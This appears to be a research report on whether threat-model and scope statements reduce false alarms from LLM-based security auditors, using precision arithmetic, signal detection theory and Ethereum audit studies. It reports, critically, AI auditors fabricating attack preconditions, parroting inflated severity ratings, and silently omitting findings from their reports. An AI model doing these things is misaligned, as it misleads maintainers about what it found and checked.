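# Whether scope and threat-model statements reduce false alarms from AI security auditors

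## What AI security auditors report and what counts as a false alarm

An AI security auditor is a language model that reads a program's code and reports security flaws in it. It usually runs as an agent, meaning it can use tools to search the code, compile and run pieces of it, and try to make them fail. Each problem it reports is a *finding*, with a location in the code and a claim about the effect. The *harness* is the instructions, tools and processing steps that engineers build around the model.

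AI security auditors find real flaws, but they also produce more findings than maintainers can comfortably check. Many of these findings are false alarms, often even though the model has read the code correctly. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a file-transfer program with billions of installations. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he called the AI-assisted reports the project receives "typically accurate and correct". In slides from the same month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he rated AI as "still weak at understanding security context".

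Much of that missing context is about what a project promises to prevent and whom it trusts. A project can write this down and give it to the auditor. It is hard to find out whether doing so reduces false alarms, and how many real flaws the auditor misses as a result, partly because people mean different things by "false alarm".

### Bugs, vulnerabilities and trust

A bug is any fault in a program's behaviour, but a vulnerability is narrower. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) govern the international catalogue that gives publicly known vulnerabilities their identifiers, called CVEs. The rules define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the definition also refers to "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A crash therefore counts as a vulnerability only if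 somebody has decided, at least tacitly, that the person causing it should not be able to.

Under the rules on physical attacks, an attack that requires having the device in hand does not count by default. It does count if the product is designed or claimed to prevent it, for example by deleting the user's data after several failed logins.

A *threat model* is a written account of such decisions: what the system protects, from whom, and what it assumes the attacker controls. In 2026 the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, asked its projects to prepare threat models for a large AI scan. According to the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, 75 project committees described what their software trusts by design, what it leaves to its operators, and what is out of scope.

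A *trust boundary* separates the parties or inputs that a system trusts from those it must defend against. (Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* notes that Microsoft uses "security boundary" for much the same thing.) In its servicing criteria for Windows, Microsoft lists a boundary between ordinary programs and the kernel, the core of the operating system. It does not count the line between administrators and the kernel as a boundary, because administrators can already switch off security features. A flaw that lets an ordinary program tamper with kernel memory is therefore a vulnerability, but the same tampering by an administrator is not.

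In this report, a *scope statement* is any text that sets out what counts as a vulnerability, whether a threat model, a list of what is in or out of scope, or a set of security assumptions. Its *exclusion list* names the kinds of finding the project does not treat as vulnerabilities. According to *not a security issue* (2026), one widely copied exclusion comes from Chrome. An attacker who is at the machine and can already run code as the user is out of scope, because a browser cannot defend against the operating system beneath it.

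### One crash, two verdicts

Suppose an AI auditor examines an image converter that reads a picture and a settings file, which controls things like output size and compression. The auditor finds that a settings file with a negative tile size makes the program write past the end of a block of memory and crash. It reports memory corruption, rates it high severity, and attaches a file that triggers the crash. The crash is real, and anyone who runs the converter with that file will see it.

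The crash would not be a vulnerability if the project's threat model included the sentence "Pictures may come from anyone; the person running the converter writes the settings file." Only someone who already controls the converter could then trigger the crash, and that person would gain nothing by doing so.

If the sentence instead read "Pictures and settings files may both come from anyone", as it might for a website that lets customers upload their own settings, a stranger could crash the server and perhaps take it over. The finding would then be a vulnerability, possibly a serious one, although the code and the crash are the same.

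Under the original sentence, the auditor has made a *scope error*, meaning that it correctly describes what the program does but wrongly reports that the behaviour matters under the declared threat model. A *code error* is a more ordinary false alarm, in which the auditor is wrong about what the program does. For example, if the converter rejected negative sizes three lines earlier and the auditor overlooked the check, the crash could never happen and the finding would be invalid under any threat model.

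People disagree about whether a bug that can be exploited only by someone who can edit a configuration file counts as a vulnerability. In October 2025 a batch of new CVEs appeared for dnsmasq, a small network server, and the exploit for each began with replacing the server's configuration file. In *Questionable CVE's reported against dnsmasq*, Mühlenhoff (2025) quotes with approval Alan Coopersmith's point that anyone able to do that could simply change the configuration. Michael Orlitzky objected that an administrator might let a group of users edit the file, accepting that they could break the service, without trusting them to run commands with full privileges. Leininger (2025), in the same thread, granted this for a particular installation but not for the dnsmasq package, which as far as Leininger knew had never claimed to be safe under those conditions. Leininger added that a CVE in the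 remote-login program OpenSSH that required writing to its own configuration "would be bonkers", but that a CVE would be proper for an appliance that lets users type a banner text and then writes it into OpenSSH's configuration, because the flaw is in the product that gave untrusted users that access.

Allbery (2025), another participant, wanted to declare outright that some projects have no security boundary between configuration and software, but also described how such simple rules decay. Somebody needs to set a couple of values from an untrusted source, and the maintainer judges it safe and agrees. After ten years of such exceptions, some settings supposedly tolerate hostile data and others do not, with no clear record of which. Many real threat models are probably in that state, and an auditor that reads one has to work from the same unclear rules.

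### Why a working exploit does not settle it

A *proof of concept* is an input or program that makes a reported flaw happen. It is an excellent test for code errors. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsed a claim that the encryption library OpenSSL had a flaw, even though some had been told to argue against it. The supposed flaw would have let an attacker decrypt messages by watching how the software reacted to malformed ones. A single practical test then showed that the flaw did not exist.

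A proof of concept does not rule out a scope error, because it shows that a behaviour occurs under certain conditions, while the dispute is over whether an attacker can create those conditions. For example, the malformed settings file crashes the converter under either version of the threat model.

*Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, written by a developer, collects examples of AI reports that assume the conditions their attacks need. One said that visitors could read a system's account file, but assumed that the web server's public folder already contained a link to it. Another assumed that a signing key had leaked. A third included a proof of concept that called an internal function directly, bypassing the checks that normally surround it. In *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), the internet company Cloudflare describes its own AI auditor and notes that an exploit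 can run and still prove nothing "because the threat model behind it is nonsense". Cloudflare therefore requires a working test and, separately, a statement of who the attacker is and which boundary the flaw crosses.

A stricter proof of concept helps somewhat. If it starts from the access a real attacker would have and goes through the program's public interfaces, it rules out cases like the internal function. But determining what access a real attacker would have still requires a threat model.

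A sensible developer would still fix the crash, since a typing mistake could also trigger it. The fix would go through the public bug tracker, without a secret disclosure, a CVE or an urgent release. Microsoft makes the same distinction in a guide to grading flaws, where cases that require an administrator raise no security concern by definition "but are still reliability issues".

In November 2026 curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, a service in which the AI company Anthropic scans open-source projects. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the team's verdicts: five vulnerabilities, 36 findings that were "just bugs", three that were not even bugs, and one whose suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned of. The last is a clear code error. Curl had recently raised its bar for the lowest severity grade and now drops issues that seem too unlikely,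 so it probably classed some of the 36 as bugs for that reason rather than because of what it trusts. An earlier scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model produced clearer scope errors. Stenberg (2026) reports that three of the five flaws the scan listed as confirmed were shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes.

### Where a scope statement can enter

An audit has two stages. In *discovery*, the auditor searches the code for candidate flaws. In *triage*, people or models decide which candidates are valid, how severe they are and what to fix first. Cloudflare's system separates the stages and runs them on different models. During discovery, some agents map the software, others look for particular classes of flaw, and another tries to disprove their findings but isn't allowed to file its own. A separate system then merges duplicates and judges whether an attacker could reach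 the flaw in the software as the company runs it.

Of 20,799 raw candidates, about 12,057 remained after the attempt to disprove them. Adding findings from another harness brought the total to 13,841. Removing 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 findings that were low-risk or filed against the wrong code left 7,245 for engineers to act on.

A scope statement can guide the auditor's search during discovery. Apache based each of its scans on the project's threat model, and CNCF, the foundation behind Kubernetes and many related projects, asks outsiders to have their scanners read a project's threat model before they file anything. Some auditors write their own threat models. Cloudflare's mapping agents do this, and Anthropic's Claude Security product drafts one from the code before a deep scan. Source code is a limited guide to trust, though, since an auditor can learn from the converter's code how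 it reads a settings file but not who will write that file.

The statement can also be used during triage to filter existing findings. CNCF suggests giving a model the threat model and the report together and asking "what aspects of the threat model does this vulnerability compromise, if any?" The software company Elastic built a similar triage pipeline for reports from outsiders, described in its *Agents vs. agents*. The model must identify the realistic attacker and determine whether that person already has equivalent access and whether the flaw needs an unusual configuration. Written rules give the model context that a general model would lack. For example, several Elastic features fetch web addresses on request, so a report of this behavior counts only if the request gets past a security control or a non-administrator can trigger it.

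If a scope or threat-model statement is used to filter findings after the search, a person can still review the rejected ones, but if it steers the search away from part of the code, there are no findings from that part to review.

### Counting false alarms

*Precision* is the share of reported findings that are valid, and it depends heavily on what counts as valid. For curl's 45 findings, it is 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any genuine fault does. On the public dashboard of its scanning programme, Anthropic (2026) defines its "true positive rate" as the share of findings that outside security firms confirm as real, including those that maintainers decline to fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts that rate at 94.2%. The curl batch is a different and much smaller sample, so the two results need not conflict.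 However, a rate defined in Anthropic's way could reach 100% without any reduction in scope errors.

Research figures should be read with the same care. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, reports 78.4% precision for an auditor named RepoAudit, helped by a component that checks the conditions along each suspect path through the code. This check guards against mistakes about what the code does, but it would not filter out the converter's crash.

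*Recall* is the share of real vulnerabilities that the auditor reports. It is much harder to measure because nobody has the full list. Cloudflare declines to give a figure for that reason and notes that repeat runs keep finding new bugs. Comparing two methods gives a partial view. In *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026), a model that looked for bugs directly found 1,824 that the researchers could reproduce, but it missed a third of the 221 that came from CrossHair, a tool that treats a program's inputs as unknowns and solves for values that break it. These are bugs in general rather than vulnerabilities, but they show that an auditor can find many bugs and still miss a large share of those another method finds.

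*Severity* is a rating of how much harm a flaw could do, usually from low to critical. It also depends on who the attacker is and what they gain, and assessors differ. Anthropic's dashboard keeps separate ratings from its model, the outside firm and the maintainer. The scanner rated one of the 45 curl findings medium, and the curl team lowered it to low. In more than 30% of analyses, early versions of Elastic's pipeline repeated the incoming report's wording without checking it independently, which can easily let an inflated rating through. Microsoft asks separately whether a flaw violates a boundary or security feature and whether it is severe enough to deserve an update. A scope statement can affect both answers.

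### What the statement has to do

The question about scope statements therefore has three parts, and a single precision figure can hide two of them.

The test of a scope or threat-model statement is whether it removes scope errors. Once the auditor has read that the operator writes the settings file, it should stop reporting the converter's crash as a vulnerability and preferably report it as a bug. Code errors don't test the statement, because telling the auditor whom to trust doesn't correct its misreading of the code.

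The stricter sentence could also lead an auditor to discard valid findings. Suppose one picture format can embed settings in the image, and the converter passes them to the same faulty routine. A stranger's picture can now cause the crash, which makes it a vulnerability even under the stricter sentence. An auditor told to trust settings might still discard the finding, which would make precision look better but leave the project with an unreported vulnerability.

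An auditor should use the threat model to adjust the severity of the findings it affects. If the website runs each conversion in a throwaway process that cannot access other customers' pictures, and the threat model mentions this, the auditor should still report the crash but give it a lower rating. If its ratings for every other flaw on the site fell too, the auditor would have become more lenient overall without getting better at judging severity.

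## What a scope statement could change in theory

An auditor that follows a scope statement perfectly will still make mistakes about the code, which limits how much the statement can raise precision. Simple algebra gives that limit and shows how precision can rise even as the auditor reports fewer real vulnerabilities.

### How far precision can rise

Suppose that without a statement an auditor reports T valid findings and F false alarms, so that its precision is T / (T + F). A share s of the false alarms are scope errors. The auditor then reads a statement and applies it correctly to a share a of those scope errors, which it drops. That removes F × s × a false alarms and leaves F(1 − sa). The auditor will sometimes misapply the statement too. If it wrongly drops a share w of the valid findings, T(1 − w) of them remain, and the new precision is

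precision = T(1 − w) / (T(1 − w) + F(1 − sa))

Suppose an auditor reports 20 valid findings and 80 false alarms, of which 40 are scope errors and 40 are code errors. If it applies the scope statement correctly to 80% of the scope errors, it drops 32 of them, leaving 48 false alarms. If it also wrongly drops 5% of the valid findings, it loses one. Precision then rises from 20% to 19/67, or about 28%. If it dropped every scope error and kept every valid finding, precision would be 20/60, or about 33%, because the 40 code errors would remain.

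Maintainers would notice even a gain of this size, since they would read about three and a half findings for every vulnerability instead of five. The possible improvement depends mostly on s. If only a tenth of the false alarms were scope errors, precision would rise to just 22% even if the auditor followed the statement perfectly. The example's value of one-half is plausible, since *SPECA* (2026), a test of an auditor on Ethereum software, attributed 56.8% of its false positives to a mistaken threat model.

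Precision is a poor measure of success by itself because it can rise even when the auditor drops valid findings. In the formula, it rises whenever w is smaller than sa, meaning whenever the auditor drops a smaller share of its valid findings than of its false alarms. In the example, sa is 0.4, so an auditor that dropped six of its 20 valid findings (w = 0.3) would still raise its precision from 20% to 14/62, or about 23%.

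A threat model could also lead the auditor to vulnerabilities it would otherwise miss, by showing which inputs strangers control. The formula leaves out this possible benefit. Finding four more vulnerabilities would raise precision in the example from 28% to 32%, nearly as much as perfect obedience would. The formula also counts all valid findings equally, although the one the auditor loses might be the most serious of the 20.

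A more serious simplification is treating a and w as independent. They probably rise together, because an auditor that reads "we trust the settings file" broadly will drop more scope errors and more real vulnerabilities. It would then be hard to tell whether the auditor had understood the statement or had only become more reluctant to report findings.

### Discrimination and strictness

Signal detection theory separates those two explanations. *Discrimination* is how well a judge tells two kinds of case apart, and *strictness* is how much evidence the judge requires before saying yes. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates the difference with a rule that calls anything with a large red nose a clown. The rule identifies every clown but also misclassifies Rudolph the reindeer as one.

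For an auditor, each case is a candidate, meaning a suspicious piece of code that it either reports or passes over. The *hit rate* is the share of real vulnerabilities that it reports. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless candidates that it reports, which is different from the share of its reports that are false. The theory assumes that the auditor has some amount of evidence against each candidate and reports those above a threshold. Real vulnerabilities have more evidence against them on average, but the two bell curves overlap, so any threshold produces some mistakes. Two numbers describe the result:

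d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position relative to the middle of a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.26) is about −0.64. Discrimination is measured by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two curves. The *criterion*, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. A higher c means the auditor needs stronger evidence before it reports a problem.

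Suppose the code contains 100 real vulnerabilities and 900 harmless candidates, and the auditor starts with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.50. A scope statement then brings the false-alarm rate down to 0.26, in one of two ways:

| Auditor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.28 | −0.64 | 17% |
| Stricter only | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.29 | 0.00 | 24% |
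| Better discrimination | 0.90 | 0.26 | 1.92 | −0.32 | 28% |

The stricter auditor is no better at telling vulnerabilities from harmless code (the 0.01 difference in d′ comes from rounding). It has only raised its threshold, and it now misses 26 vulnerabilities instead of 10. The auditor with better discrimination removes just as many false alarms and misses no more vulnerabilities than before. Both auditors have the same number of false alarms, their precision improves by a fairly similar amount, and the criterion rises in both cases. Telling them apart therefore requires d′, which can't be calculated without the hit rate.

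Precision is least informative about missed vulnerabilities when vulnerabilities are rare. Axelsson worked this out for intrusion detectors, which watch a computer's activity logs for break-ins. If 20 of a day's million log records belong to break-ins, a detector that catches all 20 and flags one harmless record in 100,000 is right in about 66% of its alarms. If it catches only 70% of the break-in records, that figure falls only to about 58%. But if it catches all 20 and flags one harmless record in 1,000, it is right in about 2% of its alarms. Axelsson thought that so many false alarms would soon teach the person on duty to ignore the alarms altogether.

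### When strictness is worth having

The stricter auditor in the table raises 216 fewer false alarms but misses 16 more vulnerabilities. That trade is worthwhile only if a missed vulnerability does less harm than 13.5 false alarms. Getting better at telling real vulnerabilities from false ones helps however much harm each kind of error does.

The theory also gives the best threshold for a judge of fixed ability. *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a drug study in monkeys, uses the standard formula, in which α is the share of cases that are real:

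β = (1 − α)/α × (value of a correct rejection − value of a false alarm) / (value of a hit − value of a miss)

best c = ln β / d′

Here α is 0.1, so the first fraction is 9. If missing a vulnerability is nine times as bad as a false alarm, β is 1 and the best c is 0, which is the stricter auditor's value. If it is 20 times as bad, the best c is about −0.62, almost exactly the auditor's original value. A project run by two overworked volunteers and one that protects bank transfers could reasonably want different thresholds from the same auditor.

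A shift of this kind did some good in an experiment with models that check mathematics. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, placed a completed check and repair of another problem in the conversation before the model's next task. In their main version of the instructions, the three models' false-alarm rates fell by 2.8 to 6.5 percentage points and their detection of real errors fell by 0.3 to 1.6 points. The threshold had moved, but the experiment detected no improvement in the models' ability to tell correct work from flawed work. Their average accuracy across the two still improved, and when the researchers examined 50 of one model's original false alarms by hand, 41 were simply wrong. They warn against relying on the benefit because it depends on where the threshold started.

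They also point out that when the hit and false-alarm rates are measured on separate sets of cases, the standard error of a change in discrimination (d′) is twice that of a change in strictness (c), because the formula for c includes a factor of ½. An experiment can therefore detect a change in strictness but miss a change in discrimination of the same size.

### Why a statement might improve discrimination

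There is a good argument that a scope statement could do more than make an auditor strict. Whether the image converter is dangerous depends on who writes its settings file, but the code is the same either way, so no reporting threshold can separate the two cases. A scope statement can include who writes the file, while an instruction to "be conservative" can only move the threshold.

If the auditor uses the scope statement properly, it will stop reporting the crash that needs a malicious settings file but keep reporting flaws in the code that reads pictures. It will report fewer of those flaws too if the statement has only made it stricter about what it reports in general.

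Experiments on other tasks suggest that strictness is easier to change than discrimination. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models different standing instructions about refusing harmful requests. Replacing a vague instruction with explicit conditions made the models readier to refuse but hardly changed their discrimination (d′ went from 2.36 to 2.35). The instructions explained how to decide but added no facts about the request, so a threat model could well do better. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tested ways of making models warier of misinformation, and most of them also changed strictness more than discrimination. A plain forewarning improved one model's discrimination, but a warning built on generated examples worsened it.

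The calculation of d′ is approximate because it assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three small models on factual questions and found that the widths differed. The slope of z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) would be 1 for equally wide curves, but it was between 0.52 and 0.84. With a slope of 0.6, an auditor that began with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.50 and only raised its threshold would reach about 0.81 and 0.26. Its calculated d′ would rise from 1.28 to 1.54 although its discrimination had not changed. A researcher can guard against this by asking the auditor how confident it is in each finding and computing both rates at several confidence cut-offs, which shows how the hit rate changes with the false-alarm rate.

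### How a statement can fail

The auditor may ignore the statement. In that case, the term *a* in the precision formula falls toward zero, and the maintainers receive the same false alarms as before. They will at least notice, because they will keep receiving findings that the statement excludes.

The auditor may also apply the statement too widely, which raises w. For example, it may dismiss the crash from a picture with embedded settings. How literally a model reads its instructions probably affects this. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes that model as literal and says it does not silently extend an instruction from one item to another. This should make overreach less common, but the auditor will also treat more cases as outside the statement.

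No scope statement covers everything. Suppose the converter can also load a colour profile, and nobody has written down where profiles come from. An auditor that finds a flaw in the profile loading has to guess whether it is in scope. It risks a scope error if it reports the flaw and a missed vulnerability if it doesn't. The statement could include a default such as "if in doubt, report it", but this would only set how strict the auditor is in unclear cases, without making those cases clearer. When Gupta and Tanwisuth added a default for uncertain cases, the models leaned further toward refusal, and d′ rose only from 2.35 to 2.41, which was not statistically significant.

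Statements also go out of date. If a new version of the converter lets customers upload settings files and the old sentence stays in the threat model, an auditor that follows its instructions correctly will dismiss a class of real vulnerabilities. Axelsson raised a similar worry about intrusion detectors with fixed policies, which cannot adapt when normal activity changes.

Finally, the statement may have been wrong from the start. An auditor can check a wrong statement about the code, such as "the converter rejects negative sizes", but it may not. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), the DeepSeek models checked false reassurances against the code less often than false alarms. Other wrong statements are about the world outside the code. For example, the maintainers may believe that operators always write the settings, unaware that a popular hosting service lets customers do it, and nothing in the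 code would reveal the mistake. An auditor that follows a wrong statement more closely will miss more vulnerabilities.

### Hidden and visible mistakes

All of these failures except the first can make the auditor drop real vulnerabilities, and whether anyone finds out depends on when in the audit it drops them. In the worked example, the auditor drops 32 false alarms and one real vulnerability. If it drops them during discovery, the maintainers receive a list of 67 findings and cannot know that the other 33 existed. The list would be the same whether the auditor examined the code and reported nothing or never examined it.

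Anthropic describes the first possibility in its guide to Claude Opus 4.8. When told to report only serious problems, the model may investigate just as thoroughly but leave out bugs it considers too minor. Precision typically rises, but measured recall can fall even though the model has become better at finding bugs. Anthropic recommends asking for every finding, with a confidence level and an estimated severity, and filtering afterwards. Its *Prompting Claude Opus 5* repeats the advice.

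If the auditor instead labels findings during triage, all 100 still exist. The maintainers can read the 67 and set aside the 33 labelled "out of scope", ideally with each label citing the sentence of the threat model it relies on. They or someone else can then check a sample of the 33. Ten findings drawn at random would include the lost vulnerability only about 30% of the time. But if the auditor had wrongly labelled six valid findings "out of scope", bringing the total set aside to 38, a sample of ten would include at least one of the six about 86% of the time. A small sample is therefore likely to reveal that a statement was badly misapplied, but it will probably miss a single mistake. If a sentence in the threat model turns out to be wrong, the maintainers can also reopen the findings that depended on it without searching the code again.

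Labelling takes more time and computing power, because the auditor works on findings that the project will put aside. A statement used during discovery can direct that effort toward inputs that strangers control, which might uncover the extra vulnerabilities that the precision formula leaves out. One compromise is to report only a count of the findings dropped under each exclusion. A sample code review policy in Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* does something similar, limiting the reviewer to five minor remarks and asking it to summarise the rest as a count. The count would not show which dropped findings were real, but a sudden jump from three to 40 would give the maintainers a reason to look.

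## Studies that sort false alarms by cause

Finding out what share of false alarms are scope errors requires deciding what was wrong with each rejected finding. In the Ethereum audit mentioned earlier, researchers traced more than half of the rejections to a mistaken threat model. Another group sorted nearly 6,000 false warnings about C, C++ and Java projects and attributed almost all of them to misreadings of the code. That group had no category for a mistaken threat model, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

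### An audit of eleven Ethereum clients

Ethereum is a public blockchain whose computers all follow one written specification. Several teams have independently written programs, called clients, that implement it. Each computer runs two clients. The consensus client agrees with the rest of the network on the next block of transactions, and the execution client carries the transactions out. The consensus client relies on answers the execution client sends over a private channel.

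In autumn 2025 a four-week contest offered $2 million for flaws in the code for Fusaka, an upgrade to Ethereum, across six consensus clients and five execution clients. *SPECA*, by Kamba and Sannai, describes entering the contest with an AI auditor of the same name. The auditor makes a checklist of what the specification says a client must or should do, finds the code responsible for each item and checks whether it complies. When one client fails an item, the auditor looks for the same mistake in the others. A person then spent about ten minutes checking each report, and about 30 more preparing each one that got past this check.

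The judges accepted 17 of the 54 submissions, or 31.5%, slightly more than the 27.6% they accepted across the whole contest. Kamba and Sannai went through the 37 rejections and gave each a single main cause:

| Cause | Meaning | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-model misalignment | Assumed a trust boundary or scope that contradicts the rules | 21 | 56.8% |
| Known or duplicate | Somebody had already published or reported the issue | 8 | 21.6% |
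| Incorrect analysis | Misread the code or reasoned badly | 5 | 13.5% |
| Out of scope | Not specific to the Fusaka upgrade | 3 | 8.1% |

Only the five cases of incorrect analysis are clearly code errors. The 21 in the first row are scope errors, and a good exclusion list might also have prevented the three in the last row. A list of known issues would have helped with some of the eight duplicates, but it could not have included reports that other contestants had only just filed.

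The first row is so large because the prompts in effect described responses from the execution client as untrusted, while the contest rules treated that client as trusted. For example, a consensus client might not check a number it receives from the execution client, and an absurd value would crash it. The flaw is real, but under the rules an attacker would first have to take over the execution client.

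SPECA therefore had a threat model of sorts, but it assumed too little trust, which produced false alarms. Carrying problems found in one client over to the next may have produced more. Thirteen of the 17 accepted findings came from this practice, but it would spread a bad assumption just as efficiently. *SPECA* doesn't report how many of the rejected findings came from it.

The human check evidently missed the mistake too. A reviewer may well be able to notice within ten minutes of reading the code that the auditor has misread a function, but a reviewer who shares the auditor's mistaken belief about the rules will approve every report based on it.

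### What the 52% assumes

If the 21 misaligned reports had never been submitted, the judges would have accepted 17 of 33, or 52%. That is the highest acceptance rate that getting the threat model right could achieve by removing those reports, and there are several reasons to expect a lower one.

Each rejected report has only one recorded cause, but it may have had several faults. A report that wrongly distrusted the execution client could also have misread the code or repeated someone else's finding. If that assumption had been corrected, some of these reports might still have been submitted and then rejected for another fault.

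It is also unclear whether all 21 rejections came from the same assumption. Kamba and Sannai say only that the mismatch "is associated with" them. Consensus clients are the ones that receive the execution client's responses, and they account for 23 of the 37 rejections in the paper's count for each client. If the execution-layer assumption explains all 21, it explains nearly every rejection for consensus clients and none for execution clients. That is possible, but it seems at least as likely that the category includes a few other disagreements with the rules, which correcting one sentence would not have fixed.

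The 52% also depends on the auditor applying the corrected statement every time and never using it to reject a valid finding. If the statement removed only half of the 21, precision would be about 39%. If it removed all 21 but also three of the accepted findings, precision would be 14 out of 30, or 47%, and the project would have lost three findings its developers wanted. Kamba and Sannai didn't code the accepted findings, so there is no way to tell how many of them depended on distrusting the execution client.

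Precision also depends on what counts as valid. Sixteen of the 17 accepted findings were informational, a grade the contest used for improvements that the client's developers adopted but that had no direct security impact. In the terms used earlier, most of them look more like bugs than vulnerabilities. The remaining finding was rated low severity. SPECA found none of the contest's five high-severity and two medium-severity issues. If only the low-severity finding counts as valid, removing the 21 reports raises precision from 2% to 3%.

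The calculation leaves out the possible benefit of saving expert time for better candidates. At up to 40 minutes each, the 21 reports may have taken as much as 14 hours. For a small team in a four-week contest, that time might matter more than the percentage.

### Trust levels as a filter

Kamba and Sannai responded with a second version of SPECA. Before the audit starts, it writes a structured list of the actors in the system, marks each as trusted, semi-trusted or untrusted, and records the boundaries between them. The auditor can then filter out findings that need an attacker with more power than the list allows. For the image converter, SPECA would mark the person who runs it as trusted and whoever supplies the picture as untrusted.

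They tested this version after the contest on the six consensus clients, which had 11 issues of low severity or above. It found three: two of the three high-severity issues, neither of the two medium ones and one of the six low ones. These results measure recall, but the paper doesn't report how many findings the new version produced or how many were false, so it doesn't show whether the list prevented a repeat of the 21 rejections. It also doesn't show whether the list affected recall, because they didn't run the same version without it.

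A later paper comes closer. Kamba, Murakami and Sannai (2026), in *Beyond Code Reasoning*, re-ran a further revised SPECA on ten programs from the contest, seven of them clients and three of them libraries. This version trusts the specification, partly trusts messages between a system's own components, and distrusts anything from outside. At the end, each finding passes through three gates. The first disputes findings in code that nothing calls. The second disputes findings whose hostile data could come only from a trusted or semi-trusted source, and the third disputes anything the contest rules exclude. The gates had this effect:

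| | Valid findings | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gates | 58 | 44 | 56.9% |
| Removed by the gates | 10 | 20 | |
| After the gates | 48 | 24 | 66.7% |

The gates were better than chance at picking out false alarms. Removing 30 findings at random would have taken out about 17 valid ones and 13 false alarms, leaving precision unchanged. The gates did remove ten valid findings (17%), all minor: eight were informational, developers had partly fixed one, and one was plausible but unconfirmed. SPECA's *Results at a glance*, a page on the project's website, describes recall as "held at 100%", which is true only of the 15 issues rated low or above. Finding all 15 also required seven checklist items that people wrote by hand. With only the items it had generated itself, SPECA found eight.

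This before-and-after measurement covers three gates together, so the trust gate's share of the improvement is unknown. The difference between the 56.9% and the 31.5% from the contest also can't safely be credited to the trust levels, because the later paper counts some plausible but unconfirmed findings as valid. The researchers had also switched from asking the model to look for bugs to asking it to prove that each checklist item holds, after looking for bugs gave 88% false positives in preliminary tests.

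The best clue about the trust gate comes from 16 false alarms that Kamba and colleagues traced back through the system. Eight came from misunderstood trust boundaries, six from misread code and two from misread specifications. The gates had caught four of the eight trust errors, but that rate partly reflects how the sample was chosen, with eight false alarms that the gates had removed and eight that they had missed. Weighting the sample to match all 44 false alarms gives a catch rate of about 45%, which is still a guess based on eight cases.

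The researchers' example of a trust error is the channel between the consensus and execution clients, which had also caused trouble in the contest. So the auditor kept making the mistake after the trust levels were in place. Kamba and colleagues trace the mistake to an early step, where the model turns the specification into checklist items, and they suggest adding explicit trust settings there. Without those settings, the model could write an item that treated the execution client as untrusted, audit the code against it and produce a confident finding, leaving a gate at the very end to reject it as out of bounds.

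Some checklist items were themselves trust assumptions, such as "the execution layer returns valid block data". The auditor tested this assumption against code that was never supposed to enforce it, whereas a person would have read it as a reason to leave the matter alone. Such items led to five of the findings that the researchers broke down by type, and none of the five counted as valid. Five is a very small number, but anyone who gives an auditor a list of assumptions should probably explain how to use them.

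A blanket rule to trust the execution client might easily lead an auditor to drop a real bug, such as one SPECA found in the re-run. Nimbus, a consensus client, read from an array without checking that the position existed, and the developers fixed it. The code was reachable both through the channel from the execution client and through a separate interface for outside requests. The trust gate is supposed to let such a finding through because the second route is untrusted.

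In *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing*, Hu, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar filter in Heimdallr, which audits smart contracts, the programs on Ethereum that hold and move money. They list unrealistic attackers, such as one who already has an administrator's private key, among the main causes of false positives. Heimdallr's verifier includes a threat-model step that discards findings that depend on outside parties misbehaving. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, adding the whole verifier raised precision from 23% to 53% but lowered the share of known vulnerabilities found from 92% to 79%. The verifier also rechecks the surrounding code and merges duplicates, and these researchers didn't test the threat-model step alone either.

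That step rules out misbehaving oracles, the services that feed contracts outside information such as prices. Yet in a separate test on 20 large thefts, Heimdallr missed three, which Hu and colleagues attribute to oracle manipulation or other components outside the code it had received. The filter may have played no part in those misses, but they show that attackers sometimes exploit the kind of party that a threat model might list as trusted.

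### A much larger count

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, ran seven AI tools and four conventional analysers, which apply fixed rules, on 24 open-source projects or parts of projects, including code from Linux and from Jenkins, a tool that automates software builds. Between them, the tools looked for eight classes of weakness, such as memory leaks and commands that an attacker can inject. The researchers sampled 6,442 warnings and counted 5,896 as false.

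Two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 355 reports by hand and drew up a list of causes. They then had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assign a cause to each of the 5,896. They checked 425 of its answers and found that 88% were right. Most of the wrong ones involved false alarms with more than one cause.

The largest group, 3,734 or 63%, was "incorrect program-point classification", in which the tool mistakes a harmless place in the code for one that matters to the weakness. For example, one tool treated Java's `Map.put`, which stores a value in a table, as a dangerous operation. Another 861, or 15%, came from truncated context, where the tool stops following the program too soon. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported a memory leak in Linux because one function returned without freeing some memory, but it missed that the function's caller frees it. In 543 cases,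 or 9%, the tool overlooked something such as a safety check or a clean-up step.

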